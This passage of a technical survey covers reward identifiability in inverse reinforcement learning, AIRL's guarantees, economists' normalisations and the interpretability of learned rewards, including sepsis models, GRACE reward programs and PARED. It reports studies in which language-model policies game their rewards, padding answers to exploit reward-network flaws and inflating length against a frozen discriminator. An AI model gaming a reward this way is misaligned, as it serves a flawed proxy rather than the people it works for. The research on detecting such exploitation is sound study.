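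The expert also has to know about the change. An expert who hasn't noticed the swap will keep turning left and appear to enjoy it. Economists usually rule this out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people have correct beliefs about what their actions lead to.

### When the expert may be irrational

Cao and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. Without that assumption, there is a further ambiguity, because odds of 4 to 1 require only that the difference in reward divided by the temperature equals log 4. The difference is 1.386 if the temperature is 1, 2.773 if it is 2, and −1.386 if it is −1. The negative temperature describes an agent who prefers room Y but systematically makes the worse choice.

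Observing these three agents in a second building wouldn't distinguish them, because their behaviour depends only on Q/T. Doubling both the reward and the temperature, or reversing the signs of both, leaves that ratio unchanged in any environment. But a competent machine that adopted the third agent's reward would go to Y.

Simplicity might seem to favour the first two. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that it does not settle the matter. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Several absurd splits are always available:

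- The expert wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The planner chooses whatever pays most at the next step, and the reward pays for doing exactly what the expert does.
- The planner chooses whatever pays least, and the reward penalises doing what the expert does.

Each of these splits into a planner and a reward is short, because it adds only a few lines to the shortest description of the behaviour. The correct split can't be much shorter, because running the correct planner on the correct reward produces the behaviour, so the pair also describes it. The correct split may well be longer, since it has to separate a person's values from their mistakes, which a description of behaviour alone doesn't need to do.

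One possible reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and nobody gives up on simplicity because the whole history could equally be called a law. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains a part that ranks outcomes and a part that searches for ways to reach them, that structure is there however we label the program. This reply has some force against the first absurd split, which hides the structure inside the planner. It is weaker where the expert makes real mistakes. A chess beginner who keeps losing the queen has a search that reliably leads to a bad outcome, and the structure of the search may not show that the beginner didn't want this outcome.

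Another reply is to add an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that fairly simple assumptions can help, but insist that the behaviour itself can't supply them. For example, suppose we assume that paying a certain toll is worth −1 to the expert, and we charge it in the left corridor. The agent with temperature 1 then goes left 60% of the time, the agent with temperature 2 goes left 71% of the time, and the perverse agent goes left 92% of the time because the toll attracts it. The experiment distinguishes all three, but only because we assumed that the expert dislikes paying the toll and by how much.

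Economists use the same approach to study beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players in which the researchers could reasonably treat the reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how the players believed serve direction affected their chances.

### Errors from the wrong model of the expert

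In practice, researchers choose a model of the expert and hope that it is close enough. Even the two usual models of noisy choice can disagree, although both make better actions exponentially more likely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent values actions as if it would act perfectly afterwards, while the soft-optimal agent used so far also values its own future randomness.

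Suppose room Y has two equally good ways to finish and room X has one. A soft-optimal agent gets a bonus of log 2 (0.693) for the extra choice in Y. If it still goes to X 80% of the time, X must be worth 2.079 more than Y. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with the same behaviour, the difference is 1.386.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the expert's ranking of rewards. An expert with a γ of 0.5 might choose between a snack now, worth 2.386, and a meal two steps later, worth 4. The meal is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 now, so the expert takes the snack 80% of the time. An observer who knows the snack's value but assumes that γ is 0.9 will infer from these choices that the meal is worth 1/0.81, or 1.23. A machine using the observer's reward would serve the snack even when both were ready, although the expert values the meal more.

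Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed how far an expert can depart from strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality and soft-optimality before each model leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. In later work they found that very mild errors in the model of the expert can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious problem for learning what people want, since nobody believes that people follow any of the three models exactly.

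### What AIRL's theory guarantees

AIRL's guarantee that g recovers the true reward depends on Fu and colleagues' assumptions of a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics and sufficiently connected states. Kang lists a fourth condition, that training reaches an exact match with a discriminator that can represent the optimum, and argues that the ambiguity about the reward returns if any of the four fails.

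When outcomes depend on chance, the expert's choices reveal only the average reward of each action. Suppose the left corridor always leads to room X, while the right corridor leads to room Y or room Z with equal probability. Raising the reward of Y by 1 and lowering that of Z by 1 leaves the expected reward of turning right unchanged, so the expert behaves the same. If the builder later makes the right corridor always lead to Y, the original and altered rewards give different predictions. Kang notes that some newer versions of AIRL use a learned model of the dynamics to handle chance, but this alone doesn't remove the ambiguity.

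The match must be exact because AIRL's learned function f otherwise also reflects differences in where the expert and the learner go. Arenz and Neumann show that, with an ideal discriminator, it is

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

AIRL then has to divide the last term between g and the shaping term.

Arenz and Neumann also dispute the original justification for AIRL. Fu and colleagues argued that the discriminator's update is the same as the maximum-likelihood update for a soft-optimal expert, as long as the policy is optimal for the current reward. Maximum likelihood compares the expert's average with the learner's, weighting all samples equally. AIRL's discriminator weights each of the expert's samples by 1 − D and each of the learner's by D. When D is one half everywhere, the weights are equal and the two updates agree apart from a factor of two. Arenz and Neumann conclude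 that the argument holds only after convergence, and only if the learner matches the expert perfectly, in which case both updates are zero. The argument so limited shows that the right reward is a fixed point of training, but not that training will reach it.

The theory of adversarial networks doesn't clearly apply to AIRL, because AIRL's discriminator contains the policy's probabilities and so changes as the policy is updated. Treating AIRL as an instance of Arenz and Neumann's non-adversarial method gives a better guarantee that it imitates the expert, but doesn't make its separation of reward from shaping any more certain.

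Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) are more optimistic in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the connectivity condition with a condition on P, the matrix of state-transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They claim that, for γ close to 1, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where I is the identity matrix. They then use random matrix theory to prove that a large, randomly drawn P almost always satisfies this condition.

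The condition isn't sufficient, however. If there are two states and every action leads to either with probability one half, P − I has rank 1, as required. But actions make no difference, so a soft-optimal expert chooses evenly among them under any state-only reward, and the better state can't be inferred from the recordings. The proof goes wrong by averaging over the expert's actions, which discards the differences between actions that identify a reward. Random matrices are also a poor model of a maze, where each position leads only to its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues' result allows for only a limited number of obstacles.

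Their experiments are more useful. They learned rewards with AIRL in mazes and on the simulated ant, then trained new policies after changing the walls, disabling two legs or doubling the legs' length. The best combination used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to learn the reward and soft actor-critic (SAC) to train the new policy. In all five tests, the new policy performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Using SAC while learning the reward worked badly, which may help explain why AIRL failed in Ni and colleagues' experiments, which also used SAC that way. Some poor transfer results are therefore probably due to the training algorithm rather than a fundamental limit on what can be learned from the demonstrations.

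### How economists choose one reward

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their standard model gives the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal agent, but it assumes that people always choose what is best for them and that their choices look random because the researcher cannot observe some of their reasons. Under this model, the two-room expert turns right 20% of the time because room Y is the better choice on those occasions. Kang proves that recorded behaviour cannot statistically distinguish the two models, so even a fully identified reward does not establish whether those right turns served the expert's interests.

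To choose one reward among the many that fit, economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero and the temperature is 1, the value of each state has to satisfy

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

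The recordings and the dynamics give every term in the equation except V, and the equation has a unique solution for V. Once V is known, the log-probabilities give Q for every action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward.

In the two-room example, a natural choice is to set the rewards for stopping and for turning right to zero. Both rooms then have a value of zero, and the start has a value of −log 0.2, or 1.609. Q for turning left is 1.609 + log 0.8 = 1.386, and since the room that follows has a value of zero, this is also the reward for turning left. The calculation gives a unique answer, that the expert likes turning left. If the expert wants room X, this answer is wrong, even though it fits the recordings perfectly.

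Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that nothing is lost when describing behaviour in the original building. But Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for predicting what happens after the swap, because setting the value of stopping to zero in both rooms assumes that the room doesn't affect that value.

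An anchor is more convincing when there is an independent reason for it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online. Readers can leave at any time, and the study sets the reward for leaving to zero, with no further reward afterwards. This let the researchers use AIRL even though the reward depends on the action. The model predicted that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The assumption about leaving could still be wrong if leaving is worth more at some times than at others, for example when a new film has just come out.

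AIRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state. This is an exclusion assumption, because it rules out rewards that depend on the action without fixing the value of any reward. Rawat and Rust say it rarely holds in economics, where people usually care about the cost of an action.

### Which predictions survive

According to Skalse and colleagues, the data are good enough for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. In route recommendation, much of the ambiguity in the reward may be harmless, because shaping doesn't change which route is best as long as the roads stay the same. Rawat and Rust report that a reward learned from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

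A change can also be predictable when it affects rewards but not dynamics. All three rewards in the shaping table predict that a toll worth −1 in the left corridor would reduce left turns from 80% to 60%, because adding the same toll to each keeps them equivalent. Their predictions for the swap differ. The table applies the test of Skalse and colleagues to the ambiguities in the two-room example and shows whether the rewards that fit the recordings make the same predictions.

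| What remains unknown | Training a competent machine in the same building | Predicting the expert's response to the toll | Predicting the expert's response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Whether to double both reward and temperature | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Whether to reverse the signs of both | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The data constrain a reward even less when it depends on both the action and the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that the data don't restrict the reward for a transition that can't happen. In the original building, nobody can turn left and arrive in Y, so such a reward could assign any value to that transition, which does happen after the swap.

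The demonstrations therefore support a class of rewards, and an algorithm's assumptions determine which member it returns. The class explains the expert to the extent that its members agree. We can use it to predict the response to the toll once we know how much the expert minds paying. Predicting the response to the swap requires a second layout or a reason to believe that the expert cares about rooms.

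## Whether people can read a learned reward

A method that recovers a reward usually stores it in a neural network, whose weights are no easier to read than a clone's.

There is still reason to expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the destination but none of the turns. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become even harder to understand relative to rewards, because machines' methods will grow more complex faster than people's aims do. Reading a learned reward also helps diagnose why a policy trained on it behaves badly, since the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning failed.

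Few researchers, however, have looked at whether people can read a learned reward. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) observe that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly use the reward as a mathematical step towards copying the expert and seldom study the reward itself.

### Looking inside a reward network

Michaud and colleagues applied tools that others had developed for image classifiers and policies to reward networks. They used saliency maps to see which parts of an image most affected the network's output, then made test images by hand to check their guesses about what the network was doing. They trained these networks directly on the true reward, which should be much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour.

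In one task, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The network receives images of the grid before and after each move. A correct rule would find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second, but the saliency map showed that the network made little use of the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. The test images confirmed this. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, and close to 0 when the agent had just reached one of two goals, leaving the other visible.

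The shortcut had surprisingly little effect on behaviour. Even in a version of the task with two goals, where the learned reward's values were badly off, policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The reward network there relied on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Hiding the display made the learned reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on that reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward under the same conditions.

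Inspection revealed real faults but couldn't show which ones mattered. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes every output but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the values of the two best states is a small change that can alter it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it, and report that the result is often much easier to understand.

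In the two-room example, one of the shaped rewards gave −3 for turning left, 2 for turning right, 4.386 for stopping in X and −2 for stopping in Y. It simplifies equally well to a single reward of 1.386 for stopping in X or a single reward of 1.386 for turning left. Both versions are easy to read, but they imply different things about what the expert wants.

Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward network fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The tuned model may learn to exploit that network's flaws, for example by padding its answers. In the more recent *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from the tuned model's behaviour. For each prompt, they take one answer from the tuned model and four from the original model, and train a new network to score the tuned model's answer highest. In tests with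 five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

A sparse autoencoder then represents the network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the network's last layer is linear, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, apart from a small reconstruction error. Another language model, GPT-4o, names each suspicious feature after reading the passages that activate it most. In a model that had learned to favour long answers, Beigi and colleagues found 22 suspicious features. Eight concerned verbose elaboration, six restatement, five unnecessary caveats and three list-like padding.

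These features detected padded answers with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen padded answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unpadded one, so 0.5 is chance. Finding the features required a set of known bad answers, typically 100 to 500, so the method is better at tracing a fault that somebody has already noticed than at discovering a new one.

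### A weighted sum of what?

An alternative is to make the reward simple from the start. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) recovers a linear reward from language models tuned to avoid toxic text. Training pushes the reward of a non-toxic answer from the tuned model above that of a toxic answer from the original model, and pairs ranked in the wrong order count double. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 88.5% for one with 410 million, slightly better than the reward used for tuning.

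Joselowitz and colleagues argue that a linear reward is interpretable because each input has a clear human meaning. A count of slurs would have one, but the inputs here are the language model's hidden representations, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. A reader therefore learns very little from a large weight on the 200th number.

The accuracy is also weaker evidence about the model's aims than it looks. The small demonstration used the tuned model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the original model's toxic outputs as bad ones. A classifier trained on pairs chosen this way would learn to detect toxicity even if the tuned model had also been pursuing something else.

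### Curves that a doctor can check

Weights on named quantities are easier to read, but a straight line is often the wrong shape. Doctors want a patient's temperature to stay within a range, and a linear reward can only say that higher is better or that lower is better. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, use a generalised additive model instead:

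g(s) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Because each measurement x has its own curve f, a reader can plot and check each curve separately, but the effect of one measurement can't depend on another. The rest of the method follows AIRL, except that the reward applies to the patient's predicted condition after treatment, because doctors choose treatments for their expected effects.

Chang and colleagues knew the true reward in a simulation of sepsis, so they could measure how much each restriction reduced the true return. The table gives the true return of policies trained with three kinds of reward.

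| Form of the learned reward | True reward is additive | True reward is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 1.698 |
| Additive | −0.894 | 1.682 |
| Neural network | −0.947 | 1.687 |
| Expert | −0.883 | 1.708 |

The additive form reduced performance very little in either case, while the linear form performed badly when the true reward was curved. Neither simulation included a true reward in which measurements interact, where an additive model would be expected to perform poorly.

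Chang and colleagues then applied the method to 9,404 intensive-care stays in which doctors treated low blood pressure. The additive model's policy chose the same treatment as the doctors 74.7% of the time, and the linear model's policy did about as well, but the two rewards were very different. The additive reward rose once average arterial pressure passed 65 and fell after 100, in line with clinical targets. The linear reward favoured lower blood pressure and deeper coma. The researchers think the linear model compensated for its poor fit by reversing the signs of correlated measurements.

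The additive curves had faults too, such as a high reward for a systolic pressure of around 200. A doctor can spot this on a plot and correct it.

Agreement with the doctors is weak evidence about either reward, partly because training began by keeping the policy close to a behavioural clone. Without that constraint, the additive version's agreement fell to 12.9%. Other readable forms have lost more accuracy. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier decision-tree reward that could handle only five measurements and reached 64%, compared with 71% for a deep network.

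### Rewards written as programs

A program can express conditions and sequences that a sum of curves can't. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward in Python after seeing demonstrations, with no description of the task. A search then improves the program:

1. Score each candidate by how well it separates expert states from other states, using AIRL's discriminator loss.
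2. Show the language model a candidate's code and the states it scored wrongly, and ask for a revision.
3. Keep the best programs and repeat.
4. In some tasks, train a policy on the best program and add the states it visits to the negative examples.

On BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions, a single GRACE program covering many tasks led to a success rate of 92%, compared with 95% for the true reward. GAIL reached 31%, although it had 2,000 demonstrations per task and GRACE had eight. The table shows average returns on simulated robots, where the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote the programs.

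| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The programs did better than the neural rewards on the first three tasks but about 9% worse on the humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state.

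Some of the programs are clear enough that a reader can find faults in them. The reward for setting a phone timer gives the full reward for entering the right digits, even if the timer never starts, and a user who wants a running timer can see the problem and change the line. In a puzzle about sorting coloured balls into two rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where the balls landed.

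The published program for Hopper is just as legible but much less informative. According to its comments, expert states tend to have negative values in features 0 and 1 and positive values in feature 5, and the code adds or subtracts accordingly. Nothing in it refers to moving forwards or staying upright. The program is a discriminator written in Python that lists how the expert's numbers differ from the learner's without explaining why.

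The code also contradicts its comments. One comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, but the line below it adds the negative number itself, which lowers the reward. With the other lines included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Anyone who can follow Python can find this mistake by hand, which would be hopeless with a neural reward. Someone who read only the comments would believe the opposite of what the program does.

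Programs also need suitable variables. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a generated reward can be precise code and still miss the intended behaviour, because the available variables leave out something important. It mentions ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning combines them. For robots that have only camera images, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) presents FLORA, which builds its reward formula from the motion in the images. A language model revises the formula's structure, and a numerical search tunes its constants on a few demonstrations.

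### Eight numbers for each answer

Wiliński and colleagues bring named features to language models. Their method, PARED, is the one described earlier that rewards a model for answers resembling the demonstrations. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns;
- the answer's mix of five topics, which a statistical model derives from its words;
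- its length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic model, D = sigmoid(w·P(z) + b), where z is the list of eight features and P(z) contains the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The model has 44 weights and a constant, few enough to print on a page. The reward is log D.

The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience has its own discriminator, so the same feature can count differently for each. A single policy, based on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, writes for both audiences and takes the intended audience as an input. During training, PARED keeps refitting the discriminators to the policy's recent answers and penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

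Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. The table adds results for each audience, on 400 new prompts per audience, and for two rival methods. As before, win rates are against the original model and exclude ties.

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | Adult | Child | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
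| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two scores as reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy to prefer the expert's answers to saved answers from the model, without a separate reward. PARED did somewhat better than DPO, so using a readable reward did not reduce quality in this test. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that PARED learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to combine the features.

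That advantage didn't hold for another model, Gemma 3-4B. Fine-tuning alone won 50.1% of comparisons, and adding PARED raised this to 61.8%, but maximising the two scores after fine-tuning raised it to 75.9%. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

### The length shortcut

In a separate experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and then froze them. The weight on length was +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and the weights on squared length were also positive. For adults, these two terms give an answer of 1,480 tokens a logit 2.4 higher than one of 574 tokens, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by about ten. The exact effect also depends on products of length with other features. In the child reward, for example, extra length adds more to the logit when the harmlessness score is high and less when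 the helpfulness score is high.

The policy found the shortcut. The table compares training with frozen and refitted discriminators, starting in both cases from the fine-tuned model.

| Discriminator | Mean length at the start | Mean length at the end | Final AUC | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 tokens | 1,480 tokens | 0.076 | 58.1% |
| Refitted | 553 tokens | 648 tokens | 0.54 | 85.8% |

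The AUC here compares the policy's answers with demonstrations the discriminator hasn't trained on. At an AUC of 0.076, the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations more than nine times out of ten, even though the policy's answers were getting worse. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the policy's answers were already slightly too long before the frozen reward made them longer.

A positive weight on length isn't suspicious by itself, since the expert may have good reasons for writing longer answers. The growing answers and the collapsing AUC showed that something was wrong, and the feature responsible could then be found by reading the weights. With a neural reward, the same warning signs would have appeared, but finding the cause would have required something like the search by Beigi and colleagues.

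### Refit the reward or keep it

Refitting suppressed the shortcut, but it also brings back the problem with GAIL's discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens by construction as the policy approaches the demonstrations. They prove that all 44 weights can be zero at the optimum exactly when the expert and the policy have the same averages for the features, their squares and their products. A person reading the reward at that point would find only zeros. Before then, the weights describe how the expert differs from the current policy, and that difference can change with every update.

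People can study and reuse a frozen reward because it stays the same, but the policy can move into regions where the reward is wrong.

People who can read a reward's weights can find a faulty feature and delete it. When Wiliński and colleagues removed the length feature and trained again from the fine-tuned model, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with one refitted adversarially. This worked because the policy had exploited a single feature that the reward could do without. If it had exploited the helpfulness score, deleting that score would have removed much of what the reward was for.

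The role of feature matching is also unclear. When training started from the original Qwen model, the policy's features moved closer to the expert's, and the AUC fell from 0.831 to 0.684. After fine-tuning, the AUC was already 0.522, so the discriminator had little left to detect. PARED training then increased a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of features from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the judge's verdicts improved. Closer matching therefore doesn't explain the improvement from 79.0% to 85.8%, and nobody has yet identified the cause.

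### Other rewards from language model demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, also treat fine-tuning as behavioural cloning and use a discriminator to improve on it. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the method avoids the adversarial loop in practice by training a neural discriminator only once, to distinguish a model's outputs after fine-tuning from its outputs before. It then uses the discriminator's score to pick the best of several answers.

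This choice of examples makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on a stronger model's style. PARED may not prevent such reliance. Its features separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's answers with an AUC of 0.875, but from GPT-5.1's own answers to neutral prompts with an AUC of only 0.676. Much of what the discriminator detects may therefore be which model wrote the answer, rather than how the answer suits an adult or a child.

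Energy-based fine-tuning, a 2026 method by Jelassi and colleagues, doesn't use a discriminator. According to Wiliński and colleagues, it rewards the policy for matching the demonstrations' average activations inside a frozen language model. The method can capture far more than eight features, but the activations have no names.

| Method | What it compares | What the reward takes as input | Changes as the policy trains |
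|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-RLignment | One model before and after fine-tuning | Text, through a neural network | No |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | A tuned model and the original | Hidden representations | No |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Demonstrations and the current policy | Activations of a frozen model | Yes |
| PARED | Demonstrations and the current policy | Eight named features | Yes |

Only PARED's reward can be read like a transport planner's formula, and even its names leave much unexplained. "Helpfulness" is the output of a language model with 27 billion parameters, so a reader can see how much weight the score has but not what makes it high. The labels that GPT-4o wrote for Beigi and colleagues' features have the same weakness.

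### What a readable reward can leave out

A reward can only use the features its designer provides. If children's answers are better because they suggest an activity to try, and none of the eight features measures that, PARED has to attribute the improvement to other features or miss it.

A learned reward can still mislead readers when it includes the right feature. If the designer of the two-room example records both the turn and the room, any pair of weights that adds up to 1.386 fits the original recordings. Many methods, including PARED, penalise large weights, which here would favour an even split of about 0.693 each. A reader would conclude that the expert values the turn and the room equally, even though the even split came only from the penalty. The reversed signs in the hospital data probably have a similar cause. Changing one input, as Sohm and colleagues did with the distance from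 peg to ball, shows how the reward responds but not whether the expert cares about that input.

Jarrett and colleagues raise a different objection, that even a correct and readable reward describes only the expert's aim. A hospital may also want to know how its doctors fall short of that aim, such as by treating too aggressively or holding mistaken beliefs about a drug. Their framework therefore adds separate, readable parameters for the expert's beliefs and limitations.

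There is also little evidence about how well people other than the designers can read learned rewards. In the work on hospital data, programs and PARED, the researchers interpreted rewards their own methods had produced. A stronger test would be to give the reward to someone else and ask them to predict what a policy trained on it would do, especially after the environment changes.

The evidence that PARED improves quality also comes from one language model's judgements. Wiliński and colleagues caution that part of the gain may reflect that model's bias toward a certain style or length. A preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the frozen reward produced by far the longest answers and they won much less often. But language models also wrote the demonstrations and scored two of the features, so the results don't yet show that PARED can recover a useful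 reward from answers written by people.
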